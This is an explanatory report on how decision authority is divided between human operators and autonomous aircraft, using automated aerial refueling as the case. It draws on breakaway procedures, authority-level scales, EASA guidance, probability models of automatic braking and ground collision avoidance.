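# Decision authority between human operators and autonomous aircraft, with automated aerial refueling as the case

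## Automated aerial refueling and the question of who decides

Aerial refueling is the transfer of fuel from one aircraft, the tanker, to another, the receiver, while both are flying. Air forces have done this routinely since the late 1940s, nearly always with a pilot at the controls of each aircraft. In the early 2000s, engineers in the United States began working on receivers that a computer flies into position, some with a safety pilot aboard and some meant to have nobody aboard.

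Automated aerial refueling raises a question of decision authority, the recognized right to settle what a system does next, even when another party disagrees. The receiver's computer, a person at a ground station and, in some designs, the tanker's crew can all command the receiver. Their commands usually agree, and then it doesn't matter who has the final say. But the two aircraft fly within a few tens of feet of each other, so when commands conflict there may be only seconds to resolve the disagreement.

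### Two ways of passing fuel

There are two methods of aerial refueling, and equipment for one does not fit the other. Theiss explains in *A Comparison of In-flight Refueling Methods for Fighter Aircraft* that the US Air Force mainly uses a boom and the US Navy uses a probe and drogue.

A boom is a rigid, telescoping tube under the tanker's tail. The receiver's pilot holds steady in a small region behind and below the tanker while the tanker's boom operator steers the tube into a receptacle on the receiver. In the other method, the tanker trails a hose with a basket, called a drogue, at its end, and the receiver's pilot flies a tube on the receiver, called a probe, into the basket. A boom delivers fuel much faster, up to 1,200 gallons a minute according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Refueling the RPAs* (2012), which matters for large aircraft. The Congressional Research Service's *Air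 Force Aerial Refueling Methods* (2006) traces the makeup of the Air Force's tanker fleet to a time when its main job was to refuel long-range bombers. The fleet can serve both kinds of receiver to some extent. The KC-135, the Air Force's main tanker since 1957, can carry a drogue adapter on its boom, and the newer KC-46A has both systems built in, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Refueling Tanker Aircraft* (2026).

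The question of authority depends on how each refueling method divides the work. With a probe and drogue, the receiver makes the contact largely alone. Engineers from Texas A&M and Virginia Tech, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine, thought that an automatic system would probably need to know the relative position of probe and drogue to within centimeters, because the probe has to touch the inner sleeve of the basket and miss the flimsy shroud around it. With a boom, the receiver's pilot flies the aircraft while the boom operator flies the boom, and neither can make the contact if the other does the job badly. They can also see each other. Alley notes in *Automated air refueling may extend future reach* that boom operators can still look down and see a pilot, but that the cockpit may one day be empty.

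The automated program that this report follows is a boom program, so the boom operator is nearly always in the picture.

### The sequence, and how to stop it

A refueling begins with the join (or rendezvous), in which the two aircraft meet at an agreed place with a vertical gap between them, normally at least 1,000 feet. The receiver then moves to precontact, a position a short way behind the boom or drogue, where it matches the tanker's speed and waits. When the tanker's crew clears it forward, it moves up to make contact. The receiver has to hold its position throughout the fuel transfer, often for many minutes. After the disconnect, it drops back and rejoins the formation beside the tanker. In the US Navy training manual hosted on the site Navy Flight Manuals, the receiver reduces power, falls back 500 feet and returns to an observation position. Once the last receiver is there, the tanker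 clears the formation to leave.

An uncrewed receiver goes through the same stages with extra stops. *Standardizing Automated Air-to-Air Refuelling* (McLaughlin and Pilling, 2018) describes a draft concept that an international working group submitted to NATO. In this concept, the receiver first flies to a transition point 1,000 feet below the tanker and 1,500 feet behind it. There the remote operator, who supervises the aircraft over a data link, checks how well the navigation is working before letting the aircraft any closer. The computer does the flying, but the operator must also approve every later move from one position to the next.

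A breakaway is the standard emergency separation of the receiver from the tanker. Under the Navy manual, any crewmember aboard either aircraft who judges the situation unsafe transmits the tanker's call sign followed by "breakaway, breakaway". The tanker immediately accelerates and climbs to the top of the altitude block reserved for the refueling. The receiver's crew pulls the throttles to idle, if safe, and descends to the bottom of the block. The manual's examples of good reasons to call a breakaway are a receiver closing too fast, a receiver overrunning the tanker, and a fire or malfunction on either aircraft. A receiver crew that loses sight of the tanker calls a breakaway immediately.

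Refueling goes ahead only if everyone involved consents, but anyone in the formation can stop it, even the most junior person. This makes sense because a needless breakaway usually does little harm. The crews can set up another rendezvous, or give up and go home.

McLaughlin and Pilling extend the rule to uncrewed aircraft by letting the operator of either the tanker or the receiver call the breakaway. They do not list the receiver's own computer among those that can call it. However, their draft has the computer act without permission in one situation, when the data link fails. The receiver then descends 1,000 feet and turns 30 degrees away from the tanker's last known position. This is uncontroversial because no operator can be reached. The difficult case is when the link works, the operator is present, and the computer's measurements show that a maneuver is needed which the operator has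 not ordered.

### Who is involved

The tanker's crew has the widest responsibility. In the draft NATO concept, the crew controls the airspace around the tanker and commands the receiver from one position to the next. The receiver's side obeys these commands but can override them, either by cancelling them or by replacing them with its own.

The pilot holds that power on a crewed receiver, and the remote operator holds it on an uncrewed one. According to the journal of the Defense Standardization Program, the remote operator monitors the aircraft's health, stands ready to change its mission, and acts as pilot in command, possibly of several aircraft at once, but does not fly with stick and rudder.

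The receiver's onboard autonomy (its computer, sensors and control software) does the flying because commands sent over a satellite link arrive late. Air & Space Forces Magazine cites a 1998 thesis by Major Jeffrey Stephenson in which the delay could reach 3.5 seconds. In an interview in Avionics' *Automated Refueling of UAVs* (2006), Hinchman of the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), the service's research arm, said that such a delay would be unacceptable in an emergency within 30 feet of another aircraft. His team therefore built in a way for someone on the tanker to command a breakaway directly, without waiting for the ground. This kept the emergency decision with a human, but it would not help if the tanker were also uncrewed. The Navy is developing an uncrewed tanker, the MQ-25, and Trimble, in *AFRL Seeks Automated Boom For Future Uncrewed Tanker*, reports that the laboratory wants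 one for boom refueling.

Air traffic controllers are also involved, though less directly. They normally keep aircraft apart, but refueling requires two aircraft to make contact, so the military takes over responsibility for their separation under an arrangement called MARSA ("military authority assumes responsibility for separation of aircraft"). *Section 5. Operations*, from the US Federal Aviation Administration, specifies when that responsibility changes hands. The military takes it when the tanker tells the controller that it accepts. The controller takes it back once the aircraft are vertically separated, the approved spacing exists and the controller has announced that MARSA has ended. In between, the controller may not assign the formation a new heading unless the tanker agrees. If the controller assigns a new course or altitude before the rendezvous is complete, MARSA ends automatically.

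This is an authority rule, a written rule specifying who holds decision authority over each function in each situation. It is a fairly good one because it has a definite starting event, an announcement that both sides hear, and a list of conditions for the return. But it settles authority only between people, who can talk to each other, and it covers only one pair of the parties involved.

### The problem as the Air Force laboratory posed it

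David Homan and Russell Urzi of AFRL addressed the wider problem in an undated briefing on requirements for mixed-criticality architectures. The briefing mentions a Boeing project that ran from June 2007 to June 2009, which suggests roughly when it was written. A mixed-criticality system runs software that varies widely in importance on the same computer. On an uncrewed aircraft, the code that keeps it in the air might share a processor with code that manages a camera. Designers like this because it saves weight and space, but certifiers must make sure that a fault in the camera software cannot bring down the aircraft.

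The architecture probably bears on who is in charge because several onboard functions issue their own commands, so the designer has to build in a way of choosing between them. Otherwise, the aircraft follows whichever command is written to the controls last.

One page of the briefing deals with what the laboratory called mixed initiative, in which either the human or the machine may start, change or stop an action. An ordinary autopilot does not qualify, because the pilot switches it on, picks a mode and switches it off. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, the final report of a separate project, contrasts the two in the same way. It describes a move from human-directed selection of modes toward "bilateral" decision-making, which includes negotiation between operator and automation.

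Homan and Urzi write that in existing practice the human always has authority. They object that the human may lack the information needed to decide, or may be unable to understand the situation in time. A remote operator with a delayed picture of two aircraft 30 feet apart could easily have both problems. Homan and Urzi therefore treat situational awareness (perceiving what matters, understanding it and predicting what comes next) and response time (the time from the onset of a hazard until a party's corrective action takes effect) as factors in who should decide, along with the consequence of a mishap, the health of the system and the workload of the people involved. Their example is automated aerial refueling. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL Completes Automated Aerial Refueling Station-Keeping Flight Test* (2006) had recently announced the first autonomous flight in the refueling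 position behind a KC-135.

The objection correctly shows that a human can be the wrong party to decide, but it does not show that the machine is the right one. The machine may also lack information, and a list of factors does not settle the decision when the factors favor different choices.

The briefing complicates the problem by identifying four parties that may each assess a situation differently: the vehicle's guidance, the ground operator, the collision avoidance system and the air traffic controller. For example, guidance might hold the planned course while the collision avoidance system detects traffic ahead and commands a climb. The controller might have another aircraft just above and have told everyone to stay level, and the operator, who can see neither aircraft, would have to respond. Two of the four are people and two are software, so neither "the human decides" nor "the machine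 decides" identifies a single party.

Homan and Urzi suggest one possible answer, an authority management specification, which would set out in advance who has authority and when. The program appears never to have published one. Its joint white paper with industry, *A Research Agenda for Mixed-Criticality Systems*, is a research agenda rather than a specification. The paper was scheduled for a workshop in San Francisco in April 2009, two months before the Boeing project ended, chaired by Urzi and engineers from Boeing, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman. The schedule that CPS Week (2009) posted for the day covers operating systems, middleware (software between the operating system and applications), multicore processors, certification tools and software failures, but has no session on authority.

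The laboratory did not drop the idea entirely. Hoffman (2009), in *Safety Certification Challenges for Future Air Force Systems*, listed "mixed initiative" among the key attributes of the uncrewed aircraft that the Air Force wanted, but his concern was the cost of proving such software safe. He argued that exhaustive testing was already neither feasible nor affordable. Part of his remedy was run time assurance, in which a monitor watches a controller in operation and switches to a trusted backup before the aircraft crosses a safety limit. Such a monitor takes control away from whoever or whatever holds it, so it contains an authority rule even if nobody has written it down as one.

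By 2015 the Air Force had accepted part of Homan and Urzi's objection. In the U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), the airman normally chooses when to invoke autonomy, but in limited cases the autonomy may take over by itself, for instance when timelines are very short or people are about to die. Decisions to use weapons stay with humans. Programmers would still need a specific time limit in place of "very short" to implement this rule.

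### A receiver that drifts

Suppose an uncrewed receiver aircraft has moved up from the precontact position behind a KC-135 and is 30 feet from the tanker. The boom operator has cleared it in. The remote operator, several hundred miles away on a satellite link, has seen a steady approach on the display and ordered the receiver to continue. Then the receiver starts to drift toward the tanker at 3 feet per second.

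The onboard computer detects the drift almost at once, but the remote operator's display still shows the steady approach of a few moments earlier. With Stephenson's delay of 3.5 seconds, the receiver covers more than 10 feet, a third of the gap, before the operator's command can take effect. The boom operator sees the receiver move but cannot yet tell whether it is already correcting, as receivers constantly do.

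The computer could back the aircraft off or begin a breakaway, but its last order from the remote operator was to continue. The operator gave that order knowing that the computer's position readings had jumped by several feet and then recovered earlier in the flight, while the aircraft was flying straight. If the drift is another false reading, backing off would waste an attempt when the receiver is short of fuel. If the drift is real, continuing could endanger the people aboard the tanker.

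## What decision authority is

Decision authority means only the recognized right to settle what happens next. In the scene of the drifting receiver, the onboard computer is moving the aircraft, the remote operator gave the last order, and the boom operator has the best view. A pilot or an engineer might say that any of the three "has authority", but would mean something different each time.

People recognize someone's authority by complying with it. Software recognizes authority only in the sense that it accepts commands from a source and ranks them above commands from other sources. If a manual gives the remote operator final authority but the flight software ranks its own guidance above the operator's commands, the people involved recognize an authority that has no effect on the aircraft.

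### Four things that are easily mistaken for it

The person or system whose inputs move the aircraft has control of it. *Authority management in human-robot systems* (Mercier, Tessier and Dehais, 2010) describes an autopilot that moves an airliner's control surfaces to reach a set altitude. The paper says the autopilot has authority over those surfaces, but "control" seems the better word, since the crew can disconnect it at any time. The paper also mentions an autopilot that has disconnected itself without the crew noticing. Nobody is then controlling the aircraft, but the captain's authority over it has not changed.

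Autonomy is what the machine can do unaided. *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems* (Tessier and Dehais, 2012) describes an autonomous agent as one that makes its own decisions, using its own situation assessment and planning. A receiver could be autonomous enough to fly the whole approach and still have to wait for permission at every stage. Conversely, the lost-link routine in the draft NATO concept is very simple, but no remote operator can overrule it while the link is down. Tessier and Dehais prefer the concept of authority partly because it applies to both people and machines, whereas autonomy describes only the machine.

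Ability is the capacity to do the job well, or in time. The computer measures the drift first and the boom operator sees it best, but neither fact gives them the right to decide. Definitions of authority often confuse ability with that right. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, defined authority in its March 2024 concept paper on machine learning as "the ability to make decisions without the need for approval from the other member". Only the "need for approval" concerns rights. If a software fault let a receiver close on the tanker without the operator's approval, the receiver would have shown the ability to do so without having the authority.

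Responsibility means having to answer for the result. It usually goes with authority, and most problems arise when a design separates the two.

### Rights of different strength

Authority over an action also comes in parts, which a designer can give to different parties.

The right to propose is the weakest. A receiver's computer might propose moving up from precontact, but the aircraft stays there until somebody answers. A party with the right to approve can keep an action from starting by withholding agreement. In the draft NATO concept, the remote operator has this right for every move from one position to the next. A veto is the right to forbid an action that will otherwise go ahead. If the operator doesn't respond, perhaps because they are busy or the link is slow, a receiver that needs approval stays where it is, while one subject only to a veto moves forward.

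An override cancels or replaces an action already under way. EASA's example is a pilot who breaks off a landing and climbs away although the automatic system has decided to continue. The right to stop is narrower because it lets someone end an action but not choose what comes next. In a breakaway, the procedure already sets what comes next, so nobody has to work it out while the aircraft are 30 feet apart. That probably helps explain why air forces can give every crewmember the right to stop.

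Someone must also decide which of these rights apply at a given moment. Saget, Legras and Coppin (2008), in *Cooperative Interface for a Swarm of UAVs*, treat this as a second level of authority. They imagine an uncrewed aircraft with three landing modes: the operator flies it by remote control, it lands itself and the operator cannot intervene, or it lands itself but the operator can disconnect the autopilot and take over. Each mode gives the operator different rights over the landing. The right to choose the mode is arguably more important, because an operator who can disconnect the autopilot loses that power as soon as someone else selects the mode that doesn't allow intervention.

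Tessier and Dehais sort designs by who may change the machine's level of autonomy. If only the human may, the design is called adjustable autonomy. The operator can step in when they see trouble coming, but performance may suffer if they react slowly or wrongly. If only the machine may, it is called adaptive autonomy. The machine can react faster, but operators cannot take over when they believe it is misbehaving. If both may, Tessier and Dehais call it mixed initiative. Homan and Urzi use that term more broadly, to cover any action.

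Tessier and Dehais say mixed initiative seems to combine the best of people and machines, provided that someone tunes it properly. But they point out that one earlier model, in which people and machines hand decisions to each other, compare their choices and detect inconsistencies, did not specify whose choice should take priority.

If the operator and the computer disagree about which mode to use, someone needs the right to settle that disagreement. That right can itself be disputed, and so on. This regress stops only where someone has written down the answer beforehand. For example, MARSA, the military separation arrangement, ends automatically, so nobody has to decide in the moment whether it still applies.

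### Consent, exception and the ten levels

Engineers have mostly used scales to describe the division of work between human and machine. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published the best-known one, which has ten levels, in 1978. In its commonly quoted form, the human does everything at level 1. The computer offers a full set of options at level 2, narrows them to a few at level 3, and recommends one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the human approves. At level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto and then acts. From level 7 it acts without asking. It always informs the human afterwards at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human.

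At level 5, management by consent, the machine may not act until a person agrees. At level 6, management by exception, it acts unless a person objects in time. Both could be described as keeping a human in charge, but an inattentive operator creates a different problem at each level. Under consent, inattention delays the machine's action. The delay matters little at precontact, where the receiver can simply wait, but it could be serious at 30 feet if the computer has to wait for consent before correcting a drift. Under exception, inattention causes no delay, but the machine's mistakes go through unchecked.

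A single level on Sheridan and Verplank's scale doesn't fully describe decision authority. It doesn't specify how long the human has to veto an action, so a system that allows a minute and one that allows half a second are both at level 6, although almost nobody could use the half-second veto. Levels 7, 8 and 9 differ in what the human is told afterwards, not in who decides. The scale also covers only one human and one computer, whereas the refueling example involves two humans and a computer, even before an air traffic controller joins in.

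The larger problem is that one machine can be at several levels at once. In the draft NATO concept, the uncrewed receiver's moves between positions are at level 5, because the remote operator approves each one. Its small corrections while holding position are at level 7 or 8. A breakaway is near the bottom of the scale, because the draft leaves that decision to people, and the lost-link turn is close to level 10. An average of these levels would not accurately describe any of the aircraft's actions.

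Researchers have dealt with this by splitting the task. EASA borrows a scheme from Parasuraman and colleagues (2000) with four functions that a designer can automate separately: acquiring information, analyzing it, making the decision and carrying it out. Saget and colleagues split each task in a similar way, and their imaginary system has one operating mode for observing and three for acting. This helps, but splitting alone does not answer three objections that Tessier and Dehais raise about levels. They object that the parties' roles cannot change within a level, that a handful of levels cannot match the variety of situations in a mission, and that the scales come with no rules for switching between levels. The last objection seems the most important for refueling, where the dispute is likely to be about whether it is time to switch.

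### One party's authority against another's

Tessier, Dehais and their colleague Mercier replaced the scale with a relation. In their account, an agent X has authority only over a resource R and relative to another agent Y, and X may have a different relation to a third agent. A resource can be physical, such as a steering wheel or a supply of energy, or it can be a task, a goal or a piece of information. So the choice between continuing and backing off can also be a resource.

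They build the relation from three rights. With access, X can use R to reach a goal, but may have to wait until Y has finished. With pre-emptability, X can take R as soon as X needs it, even while Y is using it. With a control guarantee, X can be sure that Y will not take R away once X has it.

These rights depend on each other. If X has access, X has a guarantee against Y exactly when Y lacks pre-emptability against X, so a designer cannot strengthen one party without weakening the other. The combinations that Mercier and colleagues allow fall into four patterns, which the table illustrates with examples from refueling.

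| Rights over the resource | What follows | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Both have access only | Whoever has the resource keeps it until releasing it | Two receivers share one boom |
| One has access, the other can pre-empt | The weaker party uses it until the stronger party wants it | The computer flies, and the remote operator can take over |
| One can pre-empt, the other has no access | Only one of them can ever use it | The remote operator can steer the receiver, and the boom operator cannot |
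| Both can pre-empt | Each can take the resource back from the other indefinitely | The computer and the operator can each cancel the other's last command |

Mercier and colleagues call the first pattern cooperation and the last one competition, which they describe as inefficient or even dangerous. A designer could easily create competition by accident, by giving the operator and the collision avoidance software each an override for safety.

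An authority conflict occurs when two agents are using a resource that only one of them can use at a time. In Mercier and colleagues' example, a ground robot is steering itself to a destination when its operator unexpectedly takes the joystick, so two tasks are now using the steering. The robot has access to the steering, but the operator can pre-empt it, so the operator gets control. The robot's plan depended on steering and is no longer feasible. The software has to look for a new plan, and if no plan works under the existing rights, it may have to change them.

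In their later paper, Tessier and Dehais define conflict more broadly: two agents are in conflict if a goal of one prevents the other from reaching a goal. They count every pattern except mutual access as a potential conflict, including those with a clear winner. This seems right, because the agent that a ranking overrules may still have been correct, and may not know it was overruled. In an experiment by Mercier and colleagues, 10 of 14 operators continued their own task after the robot had begun to return to base.

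### When authority and responsibility separate

Aviation law traditionally gives authority and responsibility to the same person. In the United States, section 91.3 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, makes the pilot in command "directly responsible for" the operation of the aircraft and "the final authority" over it. AOPA, an American association of aircraft owners and pilots, notes that the regulations' definition of a pilot in command also joins the two. It adds that in an emergency that needs immediate action, the pilot may break the other flight rules to deal with it.

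The rule is short, and Speciale and Venhuizen observe in *The Pilot in Command and the FARs* that the regulations often don't address significant questions. The rule refers to "an aircraft" and does not say that the pilot must be aboard, although small civil drones mostly come under a separate part of the regulations. As pilot in command, the remote operator of an uncrewed receiver has the same authority and responsibility. Holding the operator responsible for the flight is fair if the operator can also determine what happens in it.

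EASA's concept paper shows how automation complicates decision authority. It classifies systems that use machine learning by how much authority they leave to the end user, who is the pilot, controller or other person working with the system.

| Level | What the system does | End user's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps to gather and analyze information | Full |
| 1B | Helps the user to decide | Full |
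| 2A | Acts automatically, under the user's direction | Full |
| 2B | Decides and acts automatically, under the user's supervision | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts, with the user able to override for safety after an alert | Limited, upon alerting |
| 3B | Decides and acts with no user involved | Not applicable |

At level 2B the user has only partial authority, but EASA holds that a level 2 user always remains accountable for the operation. It expects to reconsider accountability only at level 3, although authority and accountability already fail to match at level 2B. EASA's defense is that a level 2 user can still intervene in every action the system takes. This is reasonable if the user is close enough, informed enough and quick enough to intervene effectively, but a remote operator on a slow link may be none of these.

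The classification is still guidance, not law. EASA (2026) has released a proposed third issue of the concept paper, which extends the classification to level 3, and took comments until August 12, 2026. A formal regulatory proposal on trustworthy AI came out in November 2025, and EASA (2026) still called it a proposal in a September 2026 paper for a conference of aviation authorities. That paper also adds a level 0 for systems that process information with no link to decisions. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade-press article, EASA says that the proposal classifies AI systems by their level of authority and that a second proposal will connect the framework to existing aviation rules. EASA regulates civil aviation, so even the finished rules would not bind an air force.

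EASA gives a system the highest level that any of its functions reaches, and that level stays the same throughout a flight. This suits the level's purpose, which is to set how much evidence a developer must supply. But it would not settle the refueling case, because a fixed level does not show a crew who decides at a particular moment.

### The late override and the boom operator

In the earlier example, the receiver is 30 feet from the tanker and closing at 3 feet per second, so it will touch the tanker in 10 seconds if nothing changes. If the remote operator needs 6 seconds to notice the drift and send an override, and the command takes effect 3.5 seconds later, the receiver will have covered 28.5 feet and will be half a second from contact.

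The operator had authority by the definition, because the operator was pilot in command, everybody recognized the right to override, and the software would have obeyed. Under the French scheme, the operator could also pre-empt the computer, but that scheme doesn't account for time. Its table of rights lists pre-emption as available "anytime", which over a satellite link refers to when the operator may send a command, not to when the aircraft responds. A right to override is only nominal against a given hazard unless the operator's response time is shorter than the time available, meaning the time during which corrective action can still prevent the mishap.

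The operator has authority over the refueling, and that authority is nominal only for this drift. Over the same link, the operator can still decide whether the receiver leaves precontact, makes a second attempt or goes home. The computer decides how to respond to the drift because it can act before the operator can, and it still has an order to continue.

The operator could have exercised authority earlier, by approving the approach and accepting how the software would behave, if somebody had settled what the computer should do about a drift that might be a false reading. The operator would then have delegated the decision and could fairly be held responsible for doing so. In this scene nobody had settled it, so the operator would answer for a collision that they had no time to prevent and had been given no chance to plan for.

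A late override can also do damage. If the computer backs the receiver off without waiting for the operator, the operator's delayed display may show the receiver leaving its position for no visible reason, and the operator may order it forward again. That order would arrive several seconds after the situation that prompted it. If the operator and the computer can each pre-empt the other, they may keep correcting each other.

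The boom operator is in almost the opposite position, unable to steer the receiver but able to order a breakaway. This is still authority, because the right to stop the refueling does not depend on control of the receiver. In the French terms, the boom operator has no access to the receiver's flight controls but can pre-empt the refueling. How useful that right is depends on who receives the order. A pilot in the receiver's cockpit would hear the call and descend. If the cockpit is empty, a spoken call reaches only the remote operator, who has to pass it on over the slow link, so the boom operator's authority over the receiver is subject to the same delay as the remote operator's. The direct breakaway command that Hinchman's team built in for the tanker removes that delay. Even without it, the tanker's crew can carry out their own half of a breakaway whether or not the receiver responds.

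## Whether the human should always have the final say

Homan and Urzi wrote that in existing practice the human always has authority, and air forces still mostly work that way. Six modified F-16s at Eglin Air Force Base now fly with autonomy software, but according to Small Wars Journal's *The F-16 Flies With AI* (2026), a human pilot commands the takeoff and keeps the authority to override the software.

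Giving the human the final say follows from a doctrine researchers call human-centered automation. As Inagaki (2011) explains in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour*, the doctrine holds that the human must be in command because the human bears the ultimate responsibility for safety.

If responsibility alone justified giving the human the final say, the human's decision would have to stand even when everyone expected it to be wrong or late. A more plausible argument adds that humans handle unforeseen situations better than machines, that the human knows enough when deciding, and that the human can act in time. This argument supports "always" only if its premises hold on every occasion.

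### The argument, premise by premise

The argument from answerability is that nobody can punish a flight computer or make it explain itself to a bereaved family. If the computer has the final say and people die, the blame may be divided among so many programmers, managers and commanders that nobody is really held responsible. Giving the decision to one person gives that person a strong reason to be careful. Aviation law places this responsibility on the pilot in command, and the Convention on Road Traffic, which Inagaki cites, places it on drivers by requiring them to have their vehicles under control "in all circumstances".

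A person with authority may still have had no chance to change the result, as with the remote operator's late override. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, argue that when time was extremely short, it may be unwise to blame the human just for having full authority. Answerability is a good reason for a human to decide at some point, but that need not be in the last few seconds, because people can also answer for what they approved beforehand.

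The claim about unforeseen situations is probably the best premise. In a situation the designers didn't foresee, a person can use knowledge that nobody thought to program into the software. If nobody wrote code to distrust the drifting receiver's position readings after they jumped earlier, only the operator can recognize that they may be wrong.

But many deadly emergencies are foreseeable, such as an aircraft flying toward a hillside or another aircraft. Improvising also takes time. Even if humans are better in strange situations, somebody still has to recognize one as it happens, and a real drift looks the same on the operator's display as a false reading.

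A defender of always giving the human the final say can point out that a person draws on many sources of information. The operator can ask the boom operator what the receiver is doing, or hear alarm in someone's voice. If the operator still lacks some fact, the obvious remedy is a better display or a warning, which would supply the fact without shifting authority away from the operator.

Inagaki and Sheridan describe three ways this can fail. A person who doesn't notice a critical fact may not realize that any action is needed. A person who notices it but misunderstands it may choose the wrong action, and one who fails to predict what comes next may act too late. A display can't prevent these failures if the person isn't looking at it or doesn't believe it. People also tend not to know when they're missing a fact, so designers can't count on them to give up the decision voluntarily.

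The best defense of the claim about time is that designers choose how much time the human gets. They can slow the approach, add stopping points and give warnings earlier. Perhaps a machine should stay out of any state in which no human could react in time. That principle is reasonable for much of a refueling, and the draft NATO concept follows it by stopping the receiver well short of the tanker. But the two aircraft must be much closer than 1,500 feet to pass fuel through a boom.

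Inagaki and Sheridan add that even someone whose understanding is completely correct may run out of time. A pilot may also be unable to act at all, in which case even an early warning is useless. Hard turns can drain blood from the brain until the pilot passes out, and *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) cites research that puts the total incapacitation at 28 seconds.

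### When a machine may act without an order

Inagaki and Sheridan call the alternative machine-initiated trading of authority, in which authority passes temporarily from the human to the machine based on the machine's own assessment, without anyone ordering it. They analyze it with two examples from driving.

In the first example, the car ahead may brake hard, and the driver may fail to respond. The traffic situation is either unsafe (U) or safe (S), and the driver is either taking the needed action (A) or not (NA). Quotation marks denote the computer's classification, so P("U"|U) is the probability that the computer classifies an unsafe situation as unsafe. The computer checks on the driver only after it has classified the traffic as unsafe, and it steps in only if it also classifies the driver as not taking the needed action.

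It can step in with a warning or by applying the brakes itself. For a warning, the probability of preventing an accident when the situation is unsafe and the driver isn't acting is:

Pw(accident prevention|U, NA) = P("U"|U) P("NA"|NA) P(IA|warning)

The computer must recognize the danger, recognize that the driver isn't braking, and then get a response. IA stands for the driver initiating an action. For automatic braking, the last factor disappears:

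Pa(accident prevention|U, NA) = P("U"|U) P("NA"|NA)

Automatic braking prevents more accidents than a warning unless drivers respond properly to every warning, in which case both prevent the same number. This holds even if the computer is unreliable, because the same errors make both less likely to prevent an accident.

There are two ways to step in when nobody needs it. The driver may already be braking without the computer detecting it:

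P(unnecessary support|U, A) = P("U"|U) P("NA"|A)

Or the road may be safe and the computer may think otherwise:

P(inappropriate support|S, NA) = P("U"|S) P("NA"|NA)

Both probabilities are the same for warnings and for automatic braking, but the consequences differ. A needless warning is annoying and may lead the driver to ignore the next one, whereas needless emergency braking may cause a rear-end collision.

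The paper contains no numbers, so the following values are invented: P("U"|U) = 0.95, P("NA"|NA) = 0.98, P(IA|warning) = 0.70, and P("U"|S) = P("NA"|A) = 0.02. Automatic braking then prevents an accident in about 93% of dangerous cases (0.95 × 0.98), and a warning does so in about 65% (0.95 × 0.98 × 0.70). The computer gives unnecessary support in 1.9% of cases where the driver is already braking, and inappropriate support in just under 2% of cases where the road is safe and the driver isn't braking.

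Every probability in the model, including those small error rates, is conditional on the true situation, and the model doesn't include how common each situation is. Suppose the computer makes 100,000 checks while the driver isn't braking, and the road is unsafe in 100 of them. The computer would brake correctly about 93 times and wrongly about 1,960 times. P("U"|S) would have to fall from 0.02 to slightly less than 0.001 for wrong interventions to be no more common than right ones.

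Inagaki and Sheridan show that a machine prevents accidents more effectively by acting than by warning, and they call such action indispensable for that purpose. They don't derive a threshold at which a machine should take over, which would also require comparing the expected losses from acting and from holding back.

### A missing action and a wrong one

Automatic braking does something that the driver failed to do. In Inagaki and Sheridan's second example, the driver is about to cause harm by changing lanes in front of a faster car. Here the computer works in the opposite order. It first looks for signs that the driver intends to change lanes, such as more frequent glances at the side mirror, and then checks whether the lane is clear.

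Here the computer can warn the driver or resist the maneuver. Under hard protection, it ignores the driver's steering for a while and the driver cannot override it. Under soft protection, the steering wheel becomes stiffer, but the driver can push through. The probabilities of preventing an accident, when the driver is starting the maneuver and the lane is unsafe, are:

Php(accident prevention|A, U) = P("A"|A) P("U"|U)

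Psp(accident prevention|A, U) = P("A"|A) P("U"|U) P(BO|soft protection)

BO means that the driver breaks off the lane change. A warning has the same formula as soft protection, with P(BO|warning) as the last factor. Hard protection again prevents the most accidents. But if the lane is clear, the computer interferes with probability P("A"|A) P("U"|S), and hard protection then prevents a safe lane change.

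Inagaki and two colleagues had tested both examples in a driving simulator, with a computer that made no errors. Drivers readily accepted automatic braking. They did not fully accept hard protection against the lane change, although it prevented more accidents than warnings did. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people will let a machine act when they have failed to, but are reluctant to let it stop them from doing something they want to do.

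Acceptance doesn't prove that the drivers were right, but there is a good reason to treat action and inaction differently. Someone who starts a maneuver has usually chosen it, perhaps because of something the computer can't detect. Doing nothing may also be a choice, but the person may instead be distracted or unconscious, so inaction is weaker evidence of a decision.

The distinction is harder to apply to the drifting receiver, because the operator ordered it to continue. But the operator gave that order before the drift began and has made no decision about the drift, so backing the receiver off is better described as supplying a missing correction. If the operator had seen the drift, remembered the earlier false readings and repeated the order, the computer would be preventing an action it had assessed as wrong, and would need much better evidence.

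### What the computer has to know

In the model, the computer can err only when it checks the situation or the driver. The model assumes that these two checks fail independently, so their probabilities can be multiplied. It also assumes that the right response is known, that the computer carries it out reliably, and that the response works.

Independence matters most when an error requires both checks to fail. If the driver isn't changing lanes and the road is safe, the computer interferes with probability P("A"|NA) P("U"|S). With 0.02 for each, that is 0.0004, and Inagaki and Sheridan treat such a double failure as negligible. But if one fault causes both errors, the probability could be as high as 0.02, fifty times greater.

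A receiver's computer could easily use the same position measurement to judge both that the gap to the tanker is closing and that nobody is correcting it. If that measurement is false, both judgments may be wrong, so the second check adds no protection. Faulty sensors have caused automatic systems on real aircraft to respond incorrectly.

The computer could also be right about the danger and still choose a bad response, because there may be more than one plausible option. A driver behind a braking car nearly always needs to brake, but a receiver that drifts could make a small correction, drop back to precontact or begin a full breakaway.

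Inagaki and Sheridan suggest reducing false alarms by letting the computer wait as long as possible to collect more information. Waiting makes a warning less useful because the driver has less time to respond, but it affects an automatic action much less, provided the machine can still act in time.

### Ground collision avoidance on fighters

The automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) on fighter aircraft works in much this way. It exists because pilots fly undamaged aircraft into the ground, often after losing consciousness or losing track of which way is up. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* cites Air Force statistics that attribute 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. Older systems only warned the pilot. The developers argue in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* that any further large reduction in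 accidents would require a system that also takes control, flies the aircraft out of danger and then returns control to the pilot.

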